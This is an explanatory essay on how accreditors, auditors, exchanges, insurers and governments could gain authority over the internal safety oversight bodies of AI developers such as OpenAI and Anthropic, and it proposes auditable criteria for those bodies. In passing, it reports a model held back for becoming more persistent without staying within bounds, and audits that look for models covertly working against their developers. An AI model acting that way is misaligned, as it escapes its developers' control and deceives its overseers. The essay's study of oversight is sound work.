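# How outside standards bodies, accreditors and auditors gain authority over AI developers' safety oversight

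## Accreditation, audit and the safety oversight bodies inside AI companies

Companies that develop advanced AI, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, have oversight bodies that review their safety decisions, including whether to train a model, whether staff may use it, and when to release it to the public. These bodies may be board committees, trusts, advisory groups or internal audit units. Hospitals, universities, banks and listed companies have long undergone accreditation or audit, in which outsiders check that an organisation does what it claims. In AI, both are new and mostly voluntary. An outsider's verdict has force only where another party can grant, withhold or withdraw something the developer needs.

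A bakery that sells gluten-free bread can illustrate how standards, audits, certification and accreditation fit together. A standard is a written set of requirements, such as that a loaf contain fewer than 20 parts per million of gluten and that staff clean the mixers between batches. An audit is an examination of evidence against stated criteria that ends in a reported conclusion. An auditor visits the bakery, reads the cleaning records, tests some loaves and writes down whether both meet the standard. Certification is a third party's formal statement that the bakery, its process or its bread meets the standard, and shoppers see it as a logo on the wrapper. Accreditation is formal recognition that a body is competent to do its job. Here it applies to the firm that audits and certifies the bakery, because shoppers can judge neither the bread nor the firm for themselves.

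The standard-setter writes the gluten limit, the accreditor checks the auditor's laboratory and training, and the auditor checks the bakery. (In medicine and higher education, the accreditor examines the hospital or university directly, and "accreditation" refers to the whole process.) None of them can force the baker to do anything, but a supermarket can put pressure on the baker by refusing to stock the bread without the logo.

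In AI, most of this chain is missing or incomplete. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency, among the influences on its approach. That is a much weaker claim than being certified. Head Topics (2026), in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, reported that OpenAI told the broadcaster NPR in November 2026 that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work inside a developer with continuing access to systems and staff. This slightly overstates the gap, because the AI Evaluator Forum had already published AEF-1, a standard on the minimum conditions under which evaluators should work. OpenAI had also partly filled the gap itself two months earlier by publishing four areas and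 seven principles for outside assessors to work to, including time to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). AI auditors still had no accreditor at the start of the year, when *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed both an accreditation programme for them and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the American body that supervises accounting firms.

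### The oversight bodies in late 2026

The business that builds OpenAI's models is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, sits above it. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that tracks OpenAI's restructuring, only the foundation appoints the corporation's directors, and it can also remove them.

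The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is part of the Foundation's board. OpenAI formed it in May 2024 and announced that September that it would become an independent oversight committee led by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). Its newest member on record is the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the world should judge OpenAI and its rivals by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

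Stop authority is the power to delay or halt training, internal use or release of a model. The SSC has this power over releases. OpenAI (2025) told governments before the Paris AI summit that the committee can delay a release until the company resolves its safety concerns. Not For Private Gain also describes a power to require risk mitigations, which comes from the restructuring agreements and is separate from the conditions that two state attorneys general placed on the committee. The public wording on training and internal use is weaker. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a statement of 18 November that covers research, internal deployment and external deployment, the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with an internal advisory group and overseen by the SSC. That wording could describe either a veto over a training run or just a briefing about it.

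The internal group is the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's 2025 rulebook for dangerous capabilities, it consists of OpenAI leaders from several departments who recommend safeguards. When OpenAI updated the framework, it explained that the SAG reviews a report on the safeguards and a companion report, assesses the remaining risk and advises on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject this advice, so the SAG cannot stop a deployment itself. The 2025 framework did not name the SAG's members, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, a news report from that year. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, though the November statement still gives the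 SAG a reviewing role. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had dismissed, is addressed to the SSC, the SAG and a third body, the Mission Advisory Council, as the holders of "oversight responsibility for safety".

It is hard to tell from outside which of these bodies stops anything. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had become more persistent at its tasks without staying reliably within bounds, and that it "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) mentions researchers' concerns but neither committee. The SSC may have used its power, or managers may have made the decision and the committee heard about it. An outside body would need to know which before crediting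 the SSC with a working veto.

Anthropic put its main safeguard into its share structure. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds Class T stock, which carries no claim on profits. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned stock market listing, the Trust can generally elect and remove the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board's authorised seats. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original design, in which the Trust would elect one of five directors at first and three later, and the trustees would get advance notice of certain major board actions. The Trust picks its own new members, and the trustees hold no equity (Anthropic, 2026). They include the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and, since October, the physicist Christopher Stubbs, whose appointment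 CNA reported in *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*.

No public document gives the Trust stop authority, such as the power to block a release. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the prospectus describes no direct power to dismiss the chief executive either. The Trust can, however, change who sits on the board and let the new directors decide. It is entitled to fill four of the seven board seats, but had filled only three when loops (2026) reviewed the company's charter in early October for *Anthropic's corporate structure*. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three others, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, entitled to break a tie.

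Commentators disagree about how secure the Trust is against the people it oversees. After the listing, a single share will give the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the filing to mean that founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. loops found no clause in the pre-listing charter that lets other shareholders overrule the Trust, and supposed that any such mechanism must be in the unpublished trust agreement. Both readings may be right, because they concern the company at different stages.

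Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Both hold seats that the Trust fills. The article also reports that because the Trust controls the board majority, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the usual rule that independent directors handle nominations. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee.

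Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have relied more plainly on their own managers. In 2025 Google DeepMind, which is part of Alphabet, described two internal councils under its own senior staff, one for responsibility and safety and one for the risks of artificial general intelligence. Under its safety framework of that year, a model past a danger threshold could be released only if an internal governance body accepted the safety case. This is a form of stop authority, but management holds it over itself. Meta's 2025 framework left such decisions to senior managers, and xAI's provided for internal "risk owners". None of the three frameworks gave an outside body a seat or a veto, though later versions may differ.

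### Why an outsider starts with no authority

Company law gives the board authority over a company's decisions. In Delaware, where Anthropic is registered, the directors manage the corporation's business or direct those who do, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. That rule gives an outside standards body no authority, however good its standard, and the board may consider, dispute or ignore its findings. Public benefit status lets directors balance the public interest against profit, but Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that this status does not make them directly accountable to anyone other than stockholders. Anthropic used the charter exception to create the Trust to supply some of the missing accountability.

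Auditors usually come in by contract. Brundage and colleagues found that developers who grant access to non-public information typically do so on bespoke terms that the public rarely sees, and that these developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. In November 2026 the nonprofit research lab Transluce agreed to spend six weeks inside OpenAI reviewing the company's tests for deception and similar behaviour, and it published the terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI approves the individual Transluce staff members, decides whether to grant any access beyond the agreed list, and sees the report in advance. It can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If the two disagree, Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives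 and then to the SSC, which is also part of OpenAI.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) treats terms like these, which vary among the four assessors OpenAI has engaged, as proof that the exercise is not independent. That is correct insofar as OpenAI has the final say. But some of the restrictions have ordinary reasons. OpenAI may screen staff for security risks and conflicts of interest, and Brundage and colleagues, who want auditors to have much deeper access, also expect them to sign restrictive nondisclosure agreements. Transluce took no payment, controls its own text and may tell the public which requests OpenAI declined. These rights are real, but Transluce has them only because OpenAI chose to grant them, and only for as long as the agreement lasts.

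### A scale of outside authority

Outside bodies differ in what they can do to a developer's decision. Six powers, in rough order of how far they reach into it, cover most cases:

1. **Advise.** The Long-Term Benefit Trust advises Anthropic's leadership on major decisions about AI risk, and the leadership decides.
2. **See.** Transluce's staff may read the raw reasoning text of OpenAI's models and transcripts of past training runs.
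3. **Publish.** Transluce may report that OpenAI refused it access, and how the refusal affected its conclusions.
4. **Withhold approval.** The certifier declines to renew the bakery's certificate, and the supermarket stops ordering.
5. **Require a change.** OpenAI's nonprofit, through the SSC, can require the company to reduce a risk.
6. **Replace people.** The Trust removes an Anthropic director and elects another.

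A body can hold one of these powers without holding those before it. The Trust has the first and the sixth, but no public document gives it the fourth. This matters because replacing directors is a slow and drastic way to respond to an imminent release. Transluce's published terms stop at the third power. Most accreditors use the fourth, which is the first power that puts more than a developer's reputation at risk. A statute can confer it directly, and California's SB 813, with its state-designated auditors, is one attempt to give outside assessors legal backing.

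### Auditing the model and auditing the body that decides

Outside inspectors can test an AI company's models. They can also examine whether its safety oversight body is able to stop a release under commercial pressure, and whether it has ever done so. Nearly all outside scrutiny of AI has been of the first kind. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes similar tasks for the four organisations that OpenAI admitted in November 2026. Apollo Research will look for models that could covertly work against their developers, METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Goodfire will analyse models during training, and Transluce will review the company's own alignment tests. None of these tasks covers how the SSC or the SAG reaches decisions.

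Brundage and colleagues argue that this leaves out much of the risk. A model can cause harm even if the developer never releases it, and the risk depends on governance as well as on software and hardware, so they want audits to cover the company's safety decision-making too. They also note that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer changes the model or the software around it. A committee changes more slowly, so if an auditor establishes that the SSC receives test results before a release date is set, and that it can move the date, those findings may still hold for later models.

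A simpler reason to audit the deciding body is that test results have no effect until somebody acts on them. Transluce will give the SSC its complete, unredacted findings, including anything about internal models that it is not allowed to publish. What happens next depends on the committee's independence, time, expertise and willingness to delay a profitable product. To check these, an auditor needs the committee's minutes, the dates it received papers, and interviews with the staff who wrote them. Brundage and colleagues recommend access to governance records and staff interviews, but Transluce's agreed list covers only models, evaluations, transcripts and safety documentation.

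An obvious objection to auditing safety committees instead of models is that companies can misrepresent committees more easily. A company can produce a charter, a meeting schedule and tidy minutes while its managers go on making decisions as before, a pattern known as ceremonial compliance. An auditor who reads only the paperwork will miss this. The auditor has to examine particular decisions, check what the tests showed at the time, and ask why the committee let the model go ahead. Auditing the committee therefore still requires someone competent to audit the model.

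## Choosing the lever: what a developer needs and who can withhold it

Suppose an auditor finds that a developer's safety committee sees test results only after managers have fixed the release date. The board can ignore the finding. To move the date, the auditor needs help from someone who holds a lever, meaning something the developer needs and the holder can refuse or take away. The holder might be a regulator, a stock exchange, an insurer or a large customer. Making the lever depend on the developer meeting a standard is called conditionality.

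### When compliance pays

A developer that weighs only money complies when

p × L > C

where p is the chance that the holder really withholds the benefit, L is the benefit's value to the developer, and C is the cost of complying, including any delay. If the developer can get part of the benefit elsewhere, only the remainder counts towards L. The chance p combines several others, since the auditor has to find the fault and report it plainly before the holder can act on it. If each of those three steps has an even chance, p is one in eight.

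Anthropic's revenue puts the size of legal penalties in context. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing an unnamed source, that the company's revenue run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $65 billion by the end of July. The figure is plausible, because The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year. At $65 billion a year, Anthropic takes in roughly $124,000 a minute, so the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation under SB 53, California's 2025 transparency law for frontier AI, equals about eight minutes of revenue. The EU's AI Act caps fines on providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If turnover, the revenue actually taken in over the year, equalled the run rate, 3% would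 be about 11 days of revenue.

The EU cap on fines is based on turnover in the preceding financial year, which for a company growing this fast is far below its current run rate. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2025 was only $2.5 billion, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). Even if the last quarter brought the year's total to twice that, the largest possible fine in 2026 would be about $150 million, less than a day's revenue at the current run rate.

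Complying can easily cost a developer more than the penalty for not complying. Suppose that giving the safety committee time to read the test results delays a new model by two weeks, and that the model would bring in a tenth of the company's revenue. The delay costs up to $250 million, less any sales that are only postponed. A $1 million penalty or a $150 million fine would not outweigh that, even if the developer were sure to pay it. A fine of 3% of the company's full $65 billion revenue would outweigh it if the developer put the chance of paying above about 13%.

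The condition leaves out a good deal, including that managers may care about safety for its own sake or misjudge p. C is also only the cost of satisfying the auditor, which may be much less than the cost of changing how the company makes decisions. A strong lever therefore produces compliance only on paper when the standard is weak. If a charter and meeting minutes are enough, for example, C is tiny and the developer will comply at once without giving its committee any more power.

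The lever with the largest L may not be the best choice, because p can fall as L grows. Withholding a very valuable benefit also hurts the party that withholds it. A government that stops paying the only hospital in a county leaves its own citizens without care. Nasdaq would face a similar problem with Anthropic, whose shares began trading there on 19 November 2026. According to The Tech Portal, Amazon and Google each held a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. Delisting the company would hurt them and every fund and employee that owned shares, and Nasdaq would lose one of its largest listings.

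A smaller sanction can put more pressure on a developer than a ruinous one if the customer or regulator is more likely to use it. Suppose that when a developer fails an audit, a customer has a 50% chance of cancelling a $10 million contract, but only a 0.01% chance of cancelling a $10 billion contract because its business depends on the product. The developer's expected loss is $5 million in the first case and $1 million in the second. This is one reason regulators sometimes limit a bank's growth instead of closing it.

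### Seven levers compared

| Lever | Who holds it | How an auditor's finding triggers it | How fast it acts | How a developer can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal permission | Regulators, under a statute | The regulator refuses or suspends permission | At once for a new product; months or years if the developer appeals | Use the model only internally, or release it in another country |
| Public contracts | Government buyers | The buyer rejects a bid or ends a contract | At award or renewal, sometimes within days | Give up government sales |
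| Stock exchange listing | Exchanges, under securities rules | The exchange refuses the shares or begins delisting | At once before listing; up to a year or more afterwards | Stay private |
| Insurance | Insurers and reinsurers | The insurer raises the price, excludes the risk or rejects a claim | Usually at yearly renewal | Pay losses out of its own cash |
| Liability in court | Courts, when someone sues | The claimant uses the finding as evidence | Years | Settle, or limit liability by contract |
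| Customers' contracts | Business customers | The customer refuses to sign or renew | At signing or renewal | Sell to less demanding customers |
| Industry body | The other members | Members suspend or expel the developer | Weeks to months | Leave |

### Legal permission and public money

Legal permission is potentially the strongest lever. A nuclear operator, for example, cannot run its reactor without a licence. US federal law requires no such licence to release a frontier model. Even where a government can keep a model off the market, as the European Commission can under the AI Act, permission to sell does not cover the developer's internal use of the model. Brundage and colleagues point out that customers also have little hold over developers such as Safe Superintelligence that do not prioritise selling to businesses, or releasing anything at all.

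American hospitals show how a private accreditor can gain authority from public money. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people, pays only hospitals that have an agreement with the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). To get one, a hospital must meet federal conditions for nursing, infection control, its governing body and other matters. State inspectors can check this on CMS's behalf, or the hospital can pay a private accreditor that CMS has approved, such as the Joint Commission, the largest of them. If the accreditor passes the hospital, CMS treats this as proof that the hospital meets the federal conditions, an arrangement called deemed status.

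The Medicare law of 1965 gave this role to the Joint Commission by name. Congress removed the privilege in 2008, and the Joint Commission now has to apply to CMS for approval, as its competitors do. CMS compares each accreditor's standards with its own. It also sends state inspectors to a sample of hospitals shortly after the accreditor visits, to see what the accreditor missed.

A hospital that loses its accreditation goes back to state inspection and keeps receiving Medicare payments. If the inspectors find a serious breach, CMS begins to end its Medicare agreement, normally over 90 days, or 23 days if patients are in immediate danger. The hospital can halt the process by fixing the fault. Losing accreditation therefore starts a process in which the government makes the final decision. A hospital can choose state inspection instead of accreditation, but either way it must meet the federal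 conditions or give up its Medicare patients, which few general hospitals could afford.

To copy this for AI, a government would first have to write its own conditions for a safety oversight body, because an auditor's approval can only substitute for an existing requirement. It would also have to buy enough for its business to matter to the developer. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits, with a stated scope, level of assurance and auditor accreditation, before they buy AI for high-stakes uses such as health and defence. They accept that this would miss developers that sell nothing to government.

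The US defence department already makes certification a condition of some contracts. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme covers contractors that hold sensitive government information, which previously vouched for their own compliance. At CMMC's middle level, a firm must meet 110 security requirements, and for many contracts an outside assessor must check that it does. A private body, the Cyber AB, accredits the assessors. A firm that falls slightly short can still win a contract if it closes the gaps within 180 days, so the department has a milder option than refusal.

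CMMC has so far made firms score their own systems, file the scores with the department, and have a senior official affirm compliance each year. A false affirmation can lead to a fraud claim. Under the timetable the department published in 2025, the wider requirement for outside certification began only on 10 November 2026, so it is too early to know whether outside certification has made contractors more secure than self-assessment did. CMMC also concerns the protection of government information, so a developer could pass even if its safety committee never met.

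Governments can also use public contracts against a developer's safety restrictions. In early 2026, after Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over military use of Anthropic's models, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology immediately, as the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* reports. No auditor had found anything wrong; Trump complained that the company was trying to make the military obey its terms of service. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was still about thirteen times that of the year before, so federal purchasing may be a weaker lever over the largest developers than its prominence suggests.

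### The audit committee rule

Stock exchanges have already forced companies to change how a board committee works. In 2001 and 2002, accounting frauds came to light at Enron and WorldCom. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned large consulting fees from the company. Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to make exchanges refuse to list any company without an independent audit committee, the board committee that oversees the accounts. The SEC did so in 2003 with Rule 10A-3.

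The rule requires every committee member to be an independent director, meaning one who takes no consulting or other fees from the company beyond board pay and is not an affiliate of the company. The committee hires, pays and oversees the outside auditor, who reports to it directly. It must have a procedure for employees to raise accounting concerns anonymously. It can hire its own lawyers and advisers, and the company must pay for them.

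A newly listed company's committee needs one independent member at listing, a majority within 90 days and only independent members within a year. A company that later breaks the rule gets a chance to fix the problem before the exchange delists the company. Companies can avoid the rule by staying private, though this may be expensive. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The Tech Portal reports that it also raised $26 billion privately at the same time from six technology companies, so a developer that an exchange turned away would still have other sources of money.

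The rule now applies to Anthropic. An exemption lets the company's president sit on the nominating committee, but no executive may sit on the audit committee. The audit committee's legal duties concern accounts, however. Rule 10A-3 gives it no power over the release of a model, and the anonymous complaints procedure covers only accounting and auditing, so it doesn't cover an employee's concern about a skipped safety test. Anthropic set up its separate safety and risk committee voluntarily.

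A safety version of the rule would be fairly easy to draft. Exchanges would refuse to list an AI developer unless it had a safety committee of independent directors with its own budget, a confidential channel for staff, and the power to appoint the outside evaluator. Under such a rule, the committee rather than OpenAI's management would have approved Transluce's assessors and decided on any extra access.

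It is less clear who could adopt such a rule. Nasdaq could propose one for the SEC's approval, but in December 2024 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit threw out the SEC's approval of Nasdaq's board diversity rules, holding that they fell outside the purposes of securities law. Opponents would probably make the same argument against a safety committee rule. Supporters could answer that a serious AI accident would be a material loss for shareholders, but a statute like Sarbanes-Oxley would be much less vulnerable to this challenge. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*, written in October 2026, described the competing AI proposals in Congress as unlikely to advance soon.

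OpenAI is the main American developer that has yet to list. It filed confidentially in June 2026, and Saini and Wang report in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* that it is expected to list by early 2027. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had ruled out a listing in 2026, citing AI safety concerns. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June, and Alphabet and Meta have been public for years. A new rule could still reach those companies, as Sarbanes-Oxley did when it applied to companies already on an exchange, which the SEC gave until 2004 to comply. But the rule would depend on the threat of delisting, which is much less believable than the threat of refusing a newcomer.

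### AI insurance and the AIUC-1 standard

Insurers could require developers to adopt better safety practices before selling them cover, without any new law. But they have little cover to withhold from the largest developers. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that the reinsurer Munich Re offers a policy covering up to $50 million for errors by AI models, which is less than seven hours of Anthropic's revenue at the July run rate. The head of Testudo, a British AI insurer, said that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. Anthropic told investors that damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large for it to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so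 it could absorb losses far larger than any policy on offer would cover.

Insurers have been preparing to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. *The coverage gap*, from aicentral, reports that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American had asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. The insurers mainly fear that a fault in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once.

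These exclusions are far from universal. The insurance broker Marsh objected to them in October and told insurers it would advise its clients to look elsewhere if they imposed any. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) reports that exclusions were still uncommon in cyber policies in December, but adds that the operator of a rogue AI agent may find it harder to use its own cover than the victim would to use theirs. Some insurers are instead selling dedicated AI policies. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* describes one from Cowbell, due in January 2027, for small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents.

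So far, insurers have mainly made firms produce records. Underwriters now ask for test results, evidence of human review, and model cards, which describe a model's uses and limits. In Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026), the insurance lawyer David Halbreich discusses how such statements can become warranties that an insurer later uses to deny a claim. That gives a company a reason to describe its safety committee accurately, but it may also give managers a reason to write less down. David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, has suggested that insurers could in some circumstances deny cover for directors and officers over a safety problem reported internally, which might make executives prefer not to receive such reports.

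The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup co-founded by former Anthropic employee Rune Kvist, has tried to tie insurance directly to a safety standard. In 2025 it launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. AIUC argues that insurers can make businesses take particular precautions to get certified (Fortune, 2025). The standard has more than 50 controls in areas such as security, reliability and accountability. An accredited audit firm collects evidence on the policies of the company seeking certification, while AIUC tests the agent every quarter and issues the certificate.

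LRQA, an assurance firm that works with AIUC, lists UiPath, Intercom and ElevenLabs among the early adopters of AIUC-1. It describes thousands of simulated attacks on certified companies' agents each quarter. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, said certification had allowed insurers to offer it AI-specific cover for the first time, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. These accounts come from companies with something to sell. They show that firms undergo tests, which is weaker evidence of safety than a fall in accidents would be. The three adopters mostly sell products to other businesses, and the certificate covers their agents and the controls around them. It does not establish whether a frontier developer's safety committee can stop a release.

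AIUC also has a conflict of interest. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* compares this with the credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The customer also chooses its auditor and decides which agent to certify. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on claims if they certified unsafe agents. The strength of this incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC itself pays, and it doesn't extend to harms that the policy excludes.

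Brundage and colleagues, two of them from AIUC, expect insurance to work mainly for the operational risks of using AI, and less well for the uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Insurance could still influence developers indirectly if businesses found that audited models were cheaper to insure and began to ask for them.

### Courts, customers and industry bodies

A court can impose losses far larger than most fines, but it does so slowly. Moran mentions a lawsuit in which a coalition of advocacy organisations alleges that Anthropic and other developers knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm. In such a case, if an auditor had warned the board that its safety committee received results too late, a claimant could use the report to show that the company knew of the problem. Once a developer is listed, shareholders can also sue over a materially false prospectus,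 including a false description of how the company oversees safety.

A company that fears a damaging report may avoid commissioning an audit or keep its scope narrow. One response is to offer audited developers some protection from lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving broad protection in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone else worse off. Mondaq reports that some people in government and the industry oppose any such protection because they think the threat of liability is what makes developers manage risk.

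Business customers can act much sooner, by refusing to sign a contract until a developer produces a certificate. Zeltser considers demand from buyers the clearest reason for a company to seek AIUC-1. Anthropic has told investors that it will depend on a limited number of customers for the foreseeable future, so a few of them could have considerable influence together. But customers tend to ask whether a product will leak their data or embarrass them, and have less reason to care about an unreleased model or harm to strangers. A customer that has built its business around one developer's models will also hesitate to switch.

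Membership of an industry body is the weakest of the seven levers when it stands alone. The Frontier Model Forum, through which several leading developers work together on safety, could expel a member, but the company could go on training and selling models. Membership mattered more to American nuclear operators. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants, and their mutual insurer made membership a condition of cover, so an operator that left would have to find another insurer.

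## Writing a standard that an oversight body can fail

A standard that calls only for "independent and effective oversight" achieves little, even if developers are under strong pressure to comply, because almost any committee meets it. The developer can point to a charter and some distinguished members, and the auditor has no specific requirement to cite in response.

The safety committee described earlier sees test results only after managers have fixed the release date. If a standard requires only "effective oversight", an auditor can criticize this arrangement but has no clear basis for recording a failure. If the standard requires that the committee receive the results before anyone sets a release date, the auditor can check which happened first and record a failure.

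### Eight criteria and how to fail them

Eight requirements cover most of what people mean by independent and effective oversight. The sample findings are invented, but an auditor could establish each one from documents and interviews.

| Requirement | Evidence an auditor would ask for | Example of a failing finding |
|---|---|---|
| **Appointment and removal:** managers neither choose nor dismiss members | Charter, shortlists, resignation letters | The chief executive proposed both new members, and nobody considered other candidates |
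| **Conflicts of interest:** members have no financial tie to the developer beyond their fee | Members' declarations, compared with lists of shareholders, customers and suppliers | A member voted on a release while her own company was negotiating a discount on the model |
| **Mandate:** the body reviews training and internal use as well as release | A list of the year's major model decisions, compared with the body's agendas | Staff used a new model for seven weeks before the committee discussed it |
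| **Right to information:** members get test results and incident reports in time to act | The date of each result and the date members received it | Members received the results two days after managers fixed the release date |
| **Staff and budget:** the body hires its own staff and outside experts | Employment contracts, budget, invoices | The committee's only analyst reports to the head of product |
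| **Stop authority:** the body can delay or halt training, internal use or release | The legal document that grants the power, and the release procedure | Engineers can release a model without the committee's approval |
| **Records:** minutes give reasons and dissenting views | Minutes and papers, compared with interviews | The minutes approve four models and give no reasons |
| **Route to the regulator:** members can report concerns without permission | Confidentiality agreements, the reporting procedure | Members need the company lawyer's consent before they contact a regulator |

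Stop authority is the hardest of these to test. A committee that has never delayed a model may be powerless, or it may never have had a good reason to delay one. Past delays are useful evidence where they exist, such as the two formal requests that the chair of OpenAI's committee described in court, according to Not For Private Gain. Otherwise, the auditor can test the mechanism by rehearsing a release without the committee's approval. It can also pick the year's closest decisions and ask each member what test result would have changed their vote. If nobody can name one, the committee was probably not making those decisions.

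The standard also has to specify how the eight results combine. If the auditor averages them, a committee that keeps excellent minutes but has no power to stop anything passes seven out of eight and scores 88%. It would be better to make some failures decisive, so that a body without timely information or stop authority fails whatever else it does well. A body with thin minutes might get six months to improve them.

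### Accreditation under the Paris Principles

The closest precedent comes from human rights. Many countries have a national human rights institution, a public body that investigates abuses, including those by the government that funds it. A safety committee is in a similar position because it relies on the developer for money, information and often members. The Paris Principles, which the UN General Assembly endorsed in 1993, set minimum conditions for these institutions, including a broad mandate, independence, a diverse membership and adequate funding.

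The Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions (GANHRI) grades its members against the principles, giving an A for full compliance and a B for partial compliance. The members are reviewed by their peers on a Sub-Committee on Accreditation, which has one representative from each of four world regions, all from A-grade institutions. The Sub-Committee reads each institution's founding law, budget and reports, questions its leaders, and makes a recommendation to GANHRI's governing Bureau. It reviews each institution every five years and can defer a decision to give the institution time to fix a problem.

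GANHRI can also open a special review between the regular ones. It did so in October 2025 after a complaint that five of one national commission's six members had been dismissed early. GANHRI considered the complaint and the commission's response, and the Sub-Committee eventually recommended that the commission keep its A status. Brundage and colleagues want a similar system for AI, with regular reviews of governance and extra ones after a serious incident or a major release.

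A downgrade reduces an institution's voice more than its funding. A-grade institutions can speak at the UN Human Rights Council, according to the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission's *The Irish Human and Equality Commission Retains “A” Status UN Accreditation*, and only they can vote or hold office in GANHRI. A downgrade is also embarrassing because 91 of GANHRI's 118 members held an A in 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *World Human Rights Organization Federation, Special Review by Human Rights Commission*.

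Often the institution cannot fix the fault itself. The Northern Ireland Human Rights Commission's *Human Rights Commission Welcomes ‘A’ Status Accreditation* recounts that in 2021 GANHRI deferred the commission's grade because it had too little money, and pressed the UK government to improve its funding. The commission later got its A. An AI safety committee could likewise use a bad grade to argue for a larger budget, but only if the board cares about the grade.

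Peer reviewers know the work, but they may later be reviewed by the colleagues they judge, and they can be slow. The Sub-Committee deferred its decision on India's commission in 2016, granted an A in 2017, deferred again in 2023 and 2024, and recommended a B in 2025. That December, a group of human rights organisations was still urging the Bureau to uphold the recommendation (Amnesty International, *GANHRI Bureau must uphold SCA's downgrade recommendation for the NHRCI*, 2025). Peer review would work even less well for AI, because there are only a few frontier developers and each committee would be reviewed by its counterparts at direct competitors.

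### Did accreditation change South Korea's rules?

South Korea's human rights commission has 11 members. The National Assembly and the president choose four each, and the chief justice chooses three. The GANHRI Sub-Committee on Accreditation's *Report of the Sub-Committee on Accreditation* (2008) criticised the lack of public consultation in these choices but still recommended an A grade. The *Report of the Sub-Committee on Accreditation* (2014) found that the commission had not carried out some of the recommendations and had not properly explained why. This time the Sub-Committee deferred the grade.

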